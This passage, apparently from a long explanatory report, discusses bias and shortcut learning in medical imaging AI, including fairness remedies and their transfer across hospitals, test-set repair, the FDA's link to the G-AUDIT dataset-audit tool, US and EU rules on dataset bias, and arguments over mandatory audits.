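Removal within each diagnosis did better on both gaps, but it led to worse calibration than ordinary training did. It can also hide real differences, for instance if one group's disease is usually more advanced. On these X-rays, even overall removal reduced the gap in error rates. Overall removal did the clearest harm on a non-medical dataset of Dutch census records, where it increased that gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.71.

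### Do the fixes survive a change of hospital?

Fairness on one collection of X-rays often doesn't carry over to others. Yang and colleagues tested their Boston models on X-rays from five other collections. Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but in five of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak.

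This happened with a model trained on Californian X-rays to recognise healthy patients. In the original data, it wrongly labelled sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap that tests on the original data would not have revealed.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the best way to choose a model when only the original hospital's data are available. Among models with an acceptable AUC, those whose representations encoded the least information about patients' demographics were fairer elsewhere, on average, than those with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. Adversarial training was the best method on average.

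This seems to conflict with Parikh and colleagues' warning, but their experiments suggest an explanation. Most well-known methods fail to remove the information completely, so earlier studies may have measured the benefit of removing only the excess. Parikh and colleagues also found excess demographic information in all their ordinary models, and they recommend keeping only as much as accurate and fair prediction requires. For a model that will move between hospitals, their mathematics favours removing the information within each diagnosis, because the model's error rates then stay equal across groups even if the disease becomes more or less common in each group, provided it looks the same.

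Some newer methods appear to transfer better than others. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) applies adversarial training to a model that learns from chest X-rays and text together. It improved racial fairness over the standard model by 44% after training on a few labelled examples and by 32% after transfer to other data. The improvement from an earlier method, FairCLIP, fell from 34% without further training to 14% after transfer. These are relative gains averaged over five measures, so they don't show how large the remaining gaps were.

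Nearly all this evidence concerns age, sex and race. The same methods might work for the cameras and image sizes that G-AUDIT ranked highest, but developers would have to test that on their own data, and few do. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a systematic review, covered 78 studies. Of these, 27 tested a model at an outside centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 0.064, and none tested a remedy for unfairness prospectively on new patients.

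### Repairing test data

A model can learn a shortcut from a flaw in its training data. The same flaw in test data doesn't change the model, but it keeps the test from revealing the model's mistakes.

The developers can repair a test set without retraining the model. They can report the AUC separately for each clinic, or resample the test photographs so that both clinics have the same cancer rate. They should also keep the original test set if its mix of patients resembles the mix the model will be used on.

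If developers repair only the training data, a successful repair can look like a failure. In the idealised model used earlier to estimate accuracy losses, a weak marker raised the AUC from 0.825 to 0.843 while its link to the diagnosis held. A retrained model that ignored the marker would therefore score 0.018 lower on the old test set, although it would be safer where the link does not hold. The developers should compare the original and retrained models on test data without the link.

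Resampling a test set makes its results less precise. If the original test set contained only ten cancers from clinic 2, each missed cancer would lower the measured sensitivity there by ten percentage points. Collecting more cases is the only real solution, but a test set needs far fewer cases than a training set, so this may be affordable even when new training data are not.

The developers also need to keep some test data untouched. If they try six remedies and choose the one with the best score on the repaired test set, part of its advantage may be luck. They should make that choice on a separate tuning set and use the outside hospital's data only once, to test the final model.

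## The FDA's part and the rules on dataset bias

FDA staff helped create G-AUDIT, but its use is voluntary. There is no public sign that the agency requires the tool, recommends it or has used it to review a device.

### What the FDA contributed

Three of the eight authors, Adarsh Subbaswamy, Mohammad Mehdi Farhangi and Nicholas Petrick, work at the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health, which reviews medical devices. The agency also helped to fund one of the Johns Hopkins authors through a research participation programme at the same centre. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education runs the programme under an agreement between the FDA and the Department of Energy. The acknowledgements give only the funded author's initials, MP, which fit Mitchell Pavlak, one of the two lead authors.

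Drenkow and colleagues state that only Johns Hopkins maintained, controlled and accessed the data, so FDA staff did not see the patients' notes. They also state that mentioning a commercial product does not imply endorsement by the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. That disclaimer concerns products named in the paper, so it does not indicate the FDA's opinion of G-AUDIT.

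The FDA had a clear reason to take part. The web page for its *Artificial Intelligence Program* lists the gaps that the agency's research should fill, including a lack of methods to understand, measure and minimise bias in AI devices. But a method that the agency's scientists helped to develop does not automatically become part of its product reviews.

### Is G-AUDIT an official FDA tool?

The device centre publishes about a hundred of its own research tools in FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*. G-AUDIT does not appear to be among them. The FDA has not evaluated whether the listed tools suit any specific use, and they rank below the standards it recognises and the development tools it has formally qualified. A manufacturer that wants to rely on a listed tool can ask the FDA for feedback before submitting a device, and could presumably also ask about G-AUDIT.

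The catalogue does include other tools for studying bias. FDA's *DRAGen* (2025) identifies the kinds of errors an image classifier might make on new populations, and draws on earlier work that Petrick co-wrote. The FDA also lists bias.myti.report, which deliberately increases a model's bias so researchers can test remedies, and DomID, which clusters medical images to find unlabelled subgroups.

DomID could help with attributes that nobody recorded. If it happened to separate photographs with rulers from those without, an auditor could add each photograph's cluster to the table as a new attribute and score it with G-AUDIT.

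### What US manufacturers have to show

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Reviewers can ask for more information about the data, but no FDA rule requires an audit like G-AUDIT.

The most relevant document is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance on what to include in a marketing submission and how to manage an AI device's risks throughout its life. In it, the FDA recommends that manufacturers:

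- describe how they collected, processed and labelled their training and test data
- keep the two sets independent
- explain how well the data represent the intended patients
- report performance for subgroups of patients

In its draft, the FDA counts differences between healthcare settings and between input devices as possible sources of bias, along with age and sex. Bias linked to a clinic or a camera would therefore be within the draft's scope. The agency does not ask for anything like G-AUDIT's utility or detectability scores.

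The guidance still seems to be a draft in early December 2026, nearly two years after the FDA issued it. The agency had received 48 submissions when the comment period closed in April 2025, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. Some commenters asked whether the guidance should cover every kind of AI or only the more advanced kinds. Medmarc, which insures medical technology companies, also noted that the final version was only a medium priority for fiscal 2026. But *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. Manufacturers won't have to follow the guidance's recommendations even after it is final.

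Other federal requirements are getting narrower. President Trump's January 2025 order to repeal AI policies seen as barriers to innovation had no immediate effect on medical devices. In December 2025, however, the health department proposed dropping its "model card" rule, which requires certified health-record software to let users see information about predictive AI tools, including how the developers checked them for fairness and validated them externally. The rule doesn't cover devices, but it is one of the few that give hospitals such information by default.

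Congress could move in the other direction. In October 2026 a senator released draft legislation that would, if enacted, give the FDA new authority over AI, according to *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

### The EU's duty to examine data for bias

The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be sufficiently representative and reflect the setting where people will use the system.

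This duty extends beyond age, sex and race. If a model misses cancers because the photograph has no ruler, the bias affects patients' health, whichever group they belong to. Audits also depend on sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, which the Act allows developers to process under strict safeguards when they need it to find and correct bias.

Article 10 does not prescribe a method or a pass mark. A G-AUDIT plot could be part of a developer's evidence, but it would not be enough on its own because it can't show that the data represent the intended patients.

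The duty does not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices. A device counts as high-risk if those laws require an outside body to assess it, which they do for most diagnostic software.

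This duty may not end up applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's device regulations that would move the devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly.

### How much evidence the public can see

Three reviews show how little evidence is available about the AI devices already on sale. In the broadest, Lunde counted the trials linked to 1,357 devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 12 devices had posted trial results, and 12 had peer-reviewed publications. Most of the studies were observational, with small, uniform patient groups and little subgroup analysis.

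A device can also have an accuracy study that does not measure patient outcomes. RAPS (2025) describes a review in JAMA Network Open that checked whether devices had such clinical performance studies when they were cleared. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* summarises the third review, which concerns subgroups. In this June 2026 paper in European Radiology, Shannon Walston and colleagues examined 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products.

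| Review | What the researchers looked for | Found in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lunde | Evaluation of outcomes such as death or illness | 3 of 1,357 devices (0.2%) |
| JAMA Network Open | A clinical performance study at clearance | 505 of 903 devices (55.9%) |
| European Radiology | Demographic details and results by subgroup | 77 of 545 studies (14%) |

The 77 studies covered 52 of the products, leaving about four in five with no published results by subgroup. Walston and colleagues found that subgroup reporting had not become more common. They also examined datasets used to test tuberculosis detectors and concluded that 67% were at risk of being too small for reliable analysis by sex.

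Suppose a detector finds 36 of 40 women with tuberculosis. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 77% to 96% by the Wilson formula, which Walston and colleagues also used. With a sample this small, a detector that seemed equally good for men and women could still be missing far more cases in women. If it found 360 of 400 cases, the interval would narrow to between 87% and 93%.

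A dataset audit can't show whether patients benefit from a device, so it wouldn't change the figure of three in 1,357. It would be more useful for interpreting existing accuracy studies. A high AUC and similar results for men and women could both come from a test set where the diagnosis can be predicted from the clinic, and an audit that included the clinic could reveal this. The subgroup review covered only sex, age and ethnicity, so even full reporting by its standards could leave cameras and clinics unexamined.

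### What a reviewer or buyer could ask for

The manufacturer would normally have to run the audit, because a hospital doesn't have the training data. The manufacturer could share the results without handing over images or patient records. The requests below would let a reviewer or buyer judge the audit as well as the device.

| Request | What a useful answer includes | Reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
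| Attributes examined | A list covering patients, equipment and care settings, with known gaps and the number of samples left out | Only age, sex and race |
| Scores | Utility and detectability with confidence intervals, separately for training and test data | A single "bias score" or a pass mark |
| Method | The bins, the surrogate model and the way the scores were adjusted | Settings chosen after seeing the ranking |
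| Expert judgement | Who reviewed each flagged attribute, whether they found a valid medical link, and why | "Experts reviewed the results", with no reasons |
| Response | What the developers changed, and the scores before and after | A deleted column in an image dataset |
| Outside results | Accuracy at each site, including cancers missed at the intended cut-off | Only one pooled AUC, or sites that also supplied training data |

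The outside results matter most, because they come from testing the product itself. If a manufacturer can supply only one item, a buyer should choose results from hospitals with different equipment over a reassuring audit. The attributes the audit flagged can help the buyer decide which hospitals to ask about.

*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) argues that the leaders who choose a health system's AI tools have the most direct influence over whether those tools narrow or widen disparities. It provides a pre-purchase checklist, sample contract clauses and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve poorer patients. These materials concern racial bias, so a buyer would need to add questions about equipment and clinics. A contract could also require the manufacturer to repeat the audit whenever it retrains the model on new data.

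### Should audits be compulsory?

Several of the groups below want stricter requirements, though none specifically calls for a compulsory audit like G-AUDIT. Duke-Margolis' *Preventing Bias and Inequities* (2022), from a health policy centre at Duke University, argues that the FDA should ensure that AI devices perform well across subgroups and should require clear labelling. The National Health Council, which represents patient organisations, supports the FDA's draft guidance as a foundation for responsible use of AI. Lunde wants evidence standards to keep pace with the speed of clearance, and blames the lack of rigorous evaluation partly on misaligned financial incentives and on a clearance system based on similarity to older devices.

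Manufacturers' incentives are a good argument for requiring them to check their datasets for bias. A manufacturer that finds a shortcut has to pay to fix it, while one that never looks can sell its product with the higher test score that the shortcut produces. Buyers can't easily tell the two products apart.

Recommendations on bias and data transparency already exist, but manufacturers are free to ignore them. They drew on more than 350 experts in 58 countries, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Xiao Liu, who led the work, said that lasting change requires "fixing the source, not just the reflection", which is also the reasoning behind auditing data before a model exists.

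The most detailed case against mandates is *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, from the Paragon Health Institute, a conservative US policy group. Paragon accepts that AI devices can fail on patients whose images differ from the training data, and that differences in equipment are a neglected cause. It objects to mandatory assessment of training data for three main reasons: the expertise could cost more than rural hospitals can afford, an assessment of a whole dataset does not show whether a device suits a particular patient, and the results may go out of date if future devices keep learning.

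The cost objection is weaker if the manufacturer audits each dataset once and gives every buyer the results. The objection about individual patients is correct. Paragon proposes a voluntary alternative called Digital Similarity Analysis, in which a doctor would use software to compare the patient's image with the device's training and test images before using the device. If the image was an outlier, the doctor could avoid the device, get a second check or give the device's result less weight.

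Similarity analysis might well flag the smartphone photograph in the two-clinic example. It would probably not flag a cancer photographed at the general practice without a ruler, because that picture would look much like hundreds of the training images. A model that relied on the ruler could still miss that cancer, so similarity analysis would complement a dataset audit but could not replace it.

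The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, worries more about delay. Its letter *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (October 2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could slow patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The letter concerns generative AI devices and takes no position on dataset audits, but it supports assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Regulators could apply the same principle to audits and expect more from software that rules out cancer without a doctor than from software that only moves urgent scans up a queue.

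It seems too early to make G-AUDIT itself compulsory. Nobody has shown that its flags predict failures in hospitals, the code does not appear to be public, and choices that the preprint leaves open can change the ranking. A manufacturer could also easily lower a required score by using wide bins, training a weak surrogate or leaving the clinic out of the table.

A duty to disclose would be easier to defend than a requirement to use a particular tool. Regulators could require manufacturers to report which attributes they examined, how they examined them and what they did about the results. A manufacturer could still do the work badly, but a reviewer could see, for example, that it hadn't examined the clinic the data came from, and ask why.
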